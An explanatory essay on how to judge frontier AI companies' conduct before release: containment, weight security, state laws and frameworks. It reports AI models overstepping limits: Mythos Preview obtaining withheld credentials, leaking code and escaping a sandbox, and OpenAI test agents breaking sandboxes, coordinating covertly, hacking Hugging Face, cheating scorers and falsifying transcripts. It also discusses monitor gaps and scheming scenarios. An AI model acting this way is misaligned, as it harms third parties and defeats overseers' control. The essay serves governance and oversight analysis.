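# How to judge whether an AI company develops its frontier models responsibly: internal safety and security, government consultation and the sharing of safety lessons

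## How a frontier model is built and used before release, and who can see it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Weeks or months pass between the start of training and public release, and a model may never be released. During that time the developer tests the model, lets its own staff use it and decides what to do with it. Judging whether a company develops such models responsibly means judging how it supervises them and guards them against theft during this period, and what it tells governments, injured parties and rival developers. Outsiders see only part of this, and how much they see varies by stage.

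### From the training run to release

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In pretraining, the developer's computers pass enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and have it predict the next fragment. They adjust the weights after each error to make later predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and produces a file of trained weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Weight security means preventing both outsiders and employees from stealing the file or tampering with it.

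Almost nobody outside the company can follow a pretraining run. A cloud provider may know how many chips its customer is using, but not what the model is learning. Even the engineers on the run mostly watch error rates and hardware faults, and they find out what the model can do only when someone tests it.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore trains it further, usually on worked examples (fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of this work now goes into agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as code execution or a web browser. Agents practise in test environments, which simulate a workplace with files, a command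 line and perhaps an imitation of the internet. A model in training may therefore already be running commands on real computers, so the measures that keep it from acting on systems outside its assignment (containment) have to work long before anyone sets a release date. The developer keeps the records of what the agents did, and outsiders see them only if the developer shares them. There are far too many records for staff to read in full, so they rely on samples and automatic monitors.

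During these months the model exists in several related versions. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved version, or checkpoint, can become the starting point for several others. One version may not have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and testers want that one because refusals can hide what a model can do. An outside tester usually gets one or a few versions. Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released version, so it matters which version the testers had.

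Internal evaluations test what a model could do if misused, such as helping to build a weapon or breaking into a network, and how it behaves when working on its own, such as whether it deceives its supervisors. Companies differ on when they run these evaluations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that nine contained commitments on the timing or frequency of evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after it. The results go to the company's own safety staff and executives. Outside assessors and government institutes sometimes run their own tests before release, but in the United States and Britain they generally need the developer's agreement, which determines what they can see.

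Once a version of a model seems useful, the company starts using it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, though the term can also cover a released model's use inside the company. Staff use such models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The internal version may have wider permissions than the product customers later get, and different safeguards. Stix and colleagues expected a growing number of the most capable systems to be used only inside the companies that made them, possibly for their whole service life. In April 2025 they acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies use their models internally, and cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, which made the same point. California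 has since begun to require large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential, so the public is not much better informed.

Some models then go to a limited group, such as selected customers, security researchers and perhaps a government agency. These users can see how the model responds to their own requests, but not its weights or how the company's staff use it. Public release opens the model to everyone through an app or a paid programming interface, so independent researchers can test it without asking the developer for permission. A few developers also publish the weights. After that, theft of the weights is no longer a concern, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

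The stages overlap, and a model can return to an earlier one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and in June 2026 released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Release therefore doesn't reliably mark when a model starts to matter to a government, or when the developer has finished making decisions about it.

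### The two documents a developer publishes

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For most readers, this account by the developer is the first detailed information about the months before release. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

A safety framework is a policy for all of a company's models that names the capabilities the company regards as dangerous and commits it to certain steps when a model reaches them. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Most of these policies work in roughly the same way. The company sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and adds security and safeguards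 when a model reaches it, and is supposed to stop if the safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's framework shows why the wording of safety commitments matters for unreleased models. In the version that METR examined, a model counts as "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and as "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At the High level, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development but needs other safeguards only before deployment, which can leave internal use largely unrestricted. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release, so they also cover internal use.

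Eleven of the twelve policies addressed the security of model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. A written policy is not evidence that a company follows it, and some of these policies have since changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold.

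### Public bodies, assessors and the industry's forum

In older sources, the US government's testing body appears under its earlier names, the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It tests frontier models and their safeguards and helps write voluntary guidance for developers. According to an Associated Press report, carried in Spanish in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, its funding was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

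That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under EU law. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of serious AI incidents and the summaries on internal use. In practice, developers file both with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

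METR, the nonprofit that produced the comparison of frameworks, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Apollo Research, where most of the team that wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* worked, specialises in tests for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Both can examine an unreleased model only when its developer gives them access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, works from outside the companies. It gathers public documents and answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of experts uses these to grade the companies. Its 2026 index covered nine companies, five of which returned the questionnaire.

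Developers also exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its member firms signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

### The laws and whom they bind

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, with nearly identical definitions. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and it has heavier duties. Because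 the definition includes developers that have only begun training, the law covers a company before it has a finished model.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version followed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a lawyers' briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, except for academic research at New York's accredited universities, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible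 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services in charge.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first US state AI law to require independent audits of compliance. It applies to the same class of companies and takes effect in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), registration with the state and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and submit to audits start on 1 January 2028. The same firm argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since the developers concerned will operate in all three states anyway. That may prove right, but as of October 2026 only California's law is in force.

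The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 it finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It did not publish the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so an outsider cannot check a company's conduct against it.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They bind any company that places such models on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing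 it is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act.

### The five criteria

None of these laws or frameworks covers the whole of a company's conduct before release. Five criteria do so between them:

- The company contains and supervises its unreleased models, in training, in tests and at work.
- It protects model weights from theft and tampering, by its own staff as well as by outsiders.
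- It consults governments early enough for their answer to change what it does.
- It reports harmful or unauthorised events to the authorities and to the people affected.
- It shares what it learns about safety with rival developers, without waiting for an incident.

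## Why judge the company and not only its latest model

All five criteria concern what a company does, and none of them measures how safe its newest model is. That choice needs a defence, because anyone can test a released model, while most of a company's conduct takes place out of sight. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can do harm before its developer releases it.
2. Tests at release come too late to prevent that harm.
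3. A company's practices persist from one model to the next.
4. Therefore a judgement of how responsibly a company develops frontier models has to include its conduct, and not only its latest model.

The argument adds conduct to the judgement and leaves the case for testing models as it was.

### Harm before release

In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described three ways an unreleased model can endanger people outside the company. Someone can steal the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees can use a powerful model for their own ends. And an agent working inside the company can pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers the company doesn't control. METR thought developing AI models was more like researching dangerous pathogens than making cars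 or toys. Cars and toys mainly endanger the people who buy them, so it makes sense to test them before sale, but the rules for pathogen research require strong security long before anyone has a product.

Three months later Stix and colleagues described two more extreme scenarios, both hypothetical. In one, a company unknowingly lets a scheming model automate its AI research, or even replace its safety researchers, and the model gathers access and resources undetected. In the other, AI systems speed up the company's own research so much that the company accumulates great power unnoticed, and democratic institutions break down, gradually or abruptly. The same report also raises the more ordinary concern that internal versions of a model may end up with weaker safeguards, because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company has less reputation at stake when no customer will see the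 model.

Evidence from real internal use came a year later and was less dramatic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities kept it from general release, records that staff could use a first early version from 24 February 2026. The company offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work on 7 April, the date of the card, after 42 days of internal use. That interval is not especially long, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it, as Stix and colleagues note. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed in June, are two configurations of a new model, so their release did not make Mythos Preview generally available.

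Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Mythos Preview. One early version, while preparing code for an employee, posted it on a public website against the employee's wishes. Another, told to stop a single evaluation job, stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In several cases, early versions obtained login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. In a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public-facing websites without being asked.

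Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The incidents were therefore not the scheming that Stix and colleagues feared, and most of the damage described was to Anthropic itself. But they show that an unreleased model can leak material and get around access limits while doing ordinary work for its developer.

Nearly all the incidents involved early versions of the model. Anthropic describes the final version as its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure it has, meaning that its behaviour best matches what Anthropic intended. Anyone who tests only the final version is testing a different version from the one the company was running on its own computers a few weeks earlier.

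### Why earlier tests are not enough

The claim that release tests come too late is partly about timing, since a test held after internal use has begun cannot prevent harm from that use. Testing the model's behaviour also does little to prevent theft, which is a separate problem. A company can end the risk from internal use by switching the model off, but as METR points out, the trained weights remain worth stealing even if nobody runs them.

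Testing a model earlier doesn't remove the need to judge the company, because early tests can miss behaviour that appears only in use. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos Preview. For the first time, it kept a new model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

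Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The worst behaviours were rare, so finding them took a large number of records. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and a one-day limit led the team to focus on the most blatant failures. The company admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first used these versions. Good early results can also increase exposure to risk. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post that reproduces a passage of the card, explains that Anthropic often gave the model wider permissions than earlier models, with less frequent human interaction, because it seemed so reliable.

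Early testing was worth doing, and Anthropic plans to repeat it, but monitoring caught the worst problems. The company decides whether to test before internal use, how long to wait and whether anyone monitors the model afterwards. Testing earlier therefore brings more of the company's conduct into the judgement.

### What carries over to the next model

Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic's practice was to allow internal use of a new version as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. The same practice applied to a series of models, so an outsider who knew about it in 2025 would have known something useful about models that did not yet exist.

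Failures can also carry over. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two ways this could happen. A company might use a misaligned model to build new models, update existing ones or monitor its own computer security. Or a disloyal employee might secretly take control of the process that checks models for worrying behaviour, making all its later results unreliable. The paper compares AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

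Practices do change, however. ARI, an American advocacy group, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. The Future of Life Institute also recorded weakened pledges to pause. Practices therefore only tend to persist, and staff, computer systems and working habits probably persist more than published promises. A verdict on conduct needs a date, and it matters whether a change tightens a practice, as Anthropic's one-day review did, or loosens one, as dropping a pledge to pause does.

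### Two companies with the same model

Suppose companies A and B release models with identical weights, so any test gives the same result on both. Before release, company A let its whole staff use the model for six months, allowed the model to change the company's code and did not monitor it. Company B gave the model to a small group, recorded what it did and widened access as staff reviewed the records. Nothing went visibly wrong at either company.

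Company A exposed outsiders to a greater risk of misuse and sabotage than Company B did, and being lucky enough to avoid harm doesn't change the risk it took. A judgement based only on their products would have to rate the two companies equally. Without records, Company A also cannot tell whether an agent left a flaw in its code or sent data outside the company, and it will use that code to build its next model.

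Even a regulator or an insurer who cares only about results should not give two identical, harmless models identical marks, because they have to form a view of the next, more capable model and have good reason to expect more trouble from A. Identical marks are right for a customer choosing between the two models today.

Now suppose that B's records reveal a dozen minor incidents and B publishes them, while A publishes none because nobody there was looking. Counting published incidents would rank A above B. Anthropic's few dozen incidents are public because it monitored its model and published what it found, so they shouldn't be compared with another company's silence as if both companies had looked equally hard.

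### Which models count as internally deployed

Company A's six months would count as internal deployment under any definition, but other cases are harder to classify. Stix and colleagues define the term by access, which only the developer may have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work the model does. The model must perform "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine-learning engineering, the production of training data, model evaluation, safety research and the upkeep of core infrastructure.

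| Case | Internal deployment for Stix and colleagues? | Internal deployment for Charnock and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| A public model helps to train its successor | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model writes training code | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased model trades shares for the company | Yes | No |
| Finished weights sit in storage and nobody uses them | No | No |

The important case is a public model that helps to train its successor. If it introduces an error into the training data, the error does the same damage whether or not customers can also use the model. Charnock and colleagues chose their definition because, they argue, most concerns are the same whether or not outsiders also have access. Read strictly, the exclusive-use definition also gives an odd result for Mythos Preview. Its internal deployment would have ended on 7 April, when partners got access, even if Anthropic's staff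 carried on with the same work. It might have ended even earlier, because the company had shared early versions with some outside pilot users.

Exclusive use does create a real problem, because outsiders cannot easily assess the abilities of a model they have never seen and so cannot estimate what a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues accept this and would discuss such cases separately, as "unreleased models". They also expect a company to nearly always use such a model for privileged tasks, which would bring it under their definition anyway. The share-trading model is an exception, though its access to financial markets means it could clearly do harm.

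When judging a company's conduct, it is safer to count any real work a model does inside the company that built it, even if outsiders can use the model too, and to ask separately whether the model is unreleased. No definition based on use covers weights in storage, so protecting them has to be a separate criterion.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Legislators face a similar choice, because a law can attach duties to particular uses of AI, to models above some technical threshold, or to the companies that build them. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, calls "where the risk attaches" the harder question in AI policy. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies, which they call entity-based regulation. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar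 year, or plans to do so in the current one.

Their case against model thresholds starts with the amount of computing used in training, which is the measure most laws use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. This was partly because it computed for longer before each answer, which a training threshold does not count. It is also unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, and a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower figure. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for reaching frontier capability below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. It recommends keeping thresholds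 only as a first screen for models that may be highly capable.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company can fail to guard a research secret, neglect to vet new employees or quietly abolish an internal safety body. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two together could be dangerous. Duties on the company can cover such cases. They also remove the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running.

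California's SB 53, signed less than three months after the paper came out, combines model-based and company-based regulation. A training threshold determines which developers it covers, but some of the duties, such as assessing the risk from internal use and protecting whistleblowers, concern the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of combination as a possible intermediate step.

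### Size is a poor measure of risk

A revenue or spending threshold can burden a large, cautious company while missing a small, reckless one. Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* criticizes SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for this reason, since smaller companies are finding it easier to obtain frontier-level computing. Lower thresholds cover more companies. A Michigan bill would apply to any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

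One form of this objection is that companies will split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer this well by pointing out that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that a sham division would be obvious. Their answer is weaker on the worry that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

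LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that fear of stifling innovation matters less where a few large companies receive large, stable investments than where many start-ups are experimenting. That makes the burden on big developers easier to justify, but size still isn't a measure of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy for risk can mislead, and spending could mislead in the same way.

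The objection is stronger against a law than against an outside assessor's judgement. A legislature has to draw a line somewhere because it is deciding whom the state may compel, but an assessor can adjust its expectations to the models a company holds. A small firm with a model that can break into hospital networks should guard it closely, while a large company with only weak models has less to guard.

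### Conduct is hard to see

SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Charnock and colleagues, who propose what developers should disclose about internal use, concede that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can be held against the company later. That is optimistic, since the record only helps if the truth comes out some other way.

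Still, judging a product and judging a company's conduct are less different than they seem. In about 29% of the records from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested, without necessarily writing this down. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in use, so test results for a finished product also need cautious reading. Outsiders can also sometimes examine conduct directly. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their strongest internal models for the first assessment of internal-use risk to span several companies.

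If outsiders can see little of a company's conduct, that is a reason to judge it with less confidence. But ignoring conduct would reward companies for taking risks where outsiders can't see them.

### A careful company can still build a dangerous model

Anthropic took more precautions with Mythos Preview than with its earlier models, but the incidents still happened. The company attributes the greater risk mainly to the model's increased abilities and the new uses they made possible, and says the model's inclinations had improved on its own tests. Careful procedures lower the chance of harm and help a company notice problems, but they cannot guarantee what training will produce. A careless company can also produce a harmless model, as company A did.

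METR therefore considers testing before release probably necessary, though not enough on its own. A company's good record does not make up for a bad test result, and a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what that model can do, however carefully its developer built it.

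## Safe use of unreleased models inside the company

A company uses its unreleased models safely if it knows what they can do, limits what they can access, monitors what they do and can stop them. These measures depend on one another. A company that underestimates a model will give it too much access. Any limit may fail, so someone has to monitor the model, and a warning is of little use unless whoever receives it has the authority to switch the model off. These requirements apply during training and testing as much as in real work.

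### Why assessment has to come before wide use

Once hundreds of employees use a model, its work spreads into the company's code, training data and safety research, and is hard to remove. A later assessment would have to find any damage the model had done there, as well as judge the model itself. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

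Early tests miss problems, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, so a company also has to widen access in steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example. The company gave a limited group of staff a model trained for long-running tasks, and they saw failures that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began to monitor whole working sessions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Few people had the model when the failures appeared, and the company could withdraw it.

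### What the law asks about internal use

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties, and the EU's Code of Practice calls on companies to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models. Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose.

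That leaves companies room to interpret the duty narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It extends the process to internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The statute lists that risk as one example of a wider category. OpenAI's wording seems to omit the risk that an employee misuses an internal model to prepare an attack, which the law seems to cover.

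The term "internal use" also doesn't clearly cover a model undergoing a capability test, since nobody is using it for work. OpenAI's most serious known incident began in such a test.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's company survey had three questions about internal deployment and sixteen about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Based on the replies and public documents, the institute's index credits Z.ai with some measures against threats from internal deployment, and Google DeepMind with adding the subject to its safety framework. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, so the reviewers had only public material on them.

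An outsider can learn from a survey only what the person filling it in knows. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for three weeks. One internal team had noticed some of this, but as late as July the leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not understand what was happening. Someone at OpenAI could have given the institute an inaccurate description of the company's controls in good faith.

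### Four groups of questions

Charnock and colleagues propose more detailed disclosures in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. This table gives invented answers to questions from the paper.

| Group | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "Our internal model is a later version of the public one and much better at finding software flaws. Here are its scores." | "Our internal models are broadly similar to our products." |
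| Usage | "It writes training code and works for up to three hours unattended. A human expert reviews 90% of changes to the training process." | "Our staff use AI to work more productively." |
| Safety mitigations | "Monitors cover all coding agents but not capability tests. Testers got past them twice, and we have fixed both faults." | "We have several layers of protection." |
| Governance | "About 300 people have access. No model may change its own weights. The engineer on call can stop any run." | "Senior leaders oversee responsible use." |

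These answers are good because an outsider can use them to estimate the risk and because they could be proven false, even though not all of them are reassuring.

Capability disclosures would do a company the most commercial harm. They can reveal a new training run long before release, and news that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, with summaries instead of raw computing figures. They recommend reporting benchmarks of research ability at each major update or every 90 days, because the tests take computing power and skilled staff to run. The strongest models may already score close to the maximum on some of these tests, in which case a plain statement of where the internal model is ahead of the public one may be more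 useful than the scores.

Usage disclosures can reveal working methods, but a company could publish the broad kinds of task and give the details only to outside assessors. Disclosure can also harm the company's reputation, so one that lets agents work for days without supervision may not want to admit it. The paper concedes that confidential reporting cannot stop a regulator from objecting, but the risk of an objection is a weak reason not to tell the regulator.

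Disclosing safety mitigations can do harm, because a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour but show the workings of monitors only to trusted third parties. Outside scrutiny is valuable. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

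A company can easily publish how it governs its unreleased models, such as who has access and which uses are forbidden. But if it has to publish unflattering findings, it may stop looking for them. A confidential review reduces that risk but leaves the public uninformed. Companies may also excuse their own rules by pointing to a rival with weaker ones.

If a company will answer only a few questions, the paper would start with these four:

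- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first is probably the most revealing, because it makes the company decide how to respond before it has a reason to play down the problem. OpenAI had seen the relevant behaviour weeks before its agents broke into another company.

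### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

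The testers had removed some safeguards so that refusals would not hide the models' ability. They relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The sandboxes had access to a shared internal service that supplied software. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and one another.

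METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and assigned one another tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

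METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks may have had no solution. Many agents had already worked out the hidden string by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

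Some agents refused to take part, and one objected on the board that the attack was off-task and unethical. Another wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. The models could evidently recognise that the attack was out of bounds, but this did not reliably stop them from taking part.

### The warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as a series of missed warnings, and the dates in the report support that summary.

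| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage still did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
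| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic brought down the shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Began to stop the runs, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

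The most damaging item is the staff's decision on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, to let the run continue. They had identified the cause and could have stopped the run. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so the public has only the company's own account of that decision.

The response on 19 July was also slow given how fast agents work. The alert came at 12:03 and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI then had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

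OpenAI had tools that might have helped. It already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning, on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the ExploitGym tests. If OpenAI had said in June that it monitored its internal agents, the claim would have been mostly true but quite misleading. Outsiders should therefore always ask which activities the monitoring leaves out.

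OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

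Training had made the problem worse. When OpenAI reviewed earlier runs, it found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed the systems around them, and had sometimes received a reward for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more common. OpenAI had carefully measured the model's hacking ability but learned about these behaviours only afterwards.

### What OpenAI changed

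OpenAI now runs high-risk model-written code in more strongly isolated sandboxes behind two separate network barriers, so that one failure should not open a path to the internet. It requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For Astra, its next flagship model, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task turns out to be broken and report the problem.

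OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing needed for monitoring on this scale at about 20% of what the monitored models use. A company that commits this much computing to monitoring gives better evidence that it takes safety seriously than one that only describes its monitors.

The most important change may be that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Under the new rule, staff should stop even if they are unsure whether the alert is real. People still have to carry the rule out, though OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

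### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training its next product more than once in 2026, which is harder for a company under commercial pressure than stopping a single test.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

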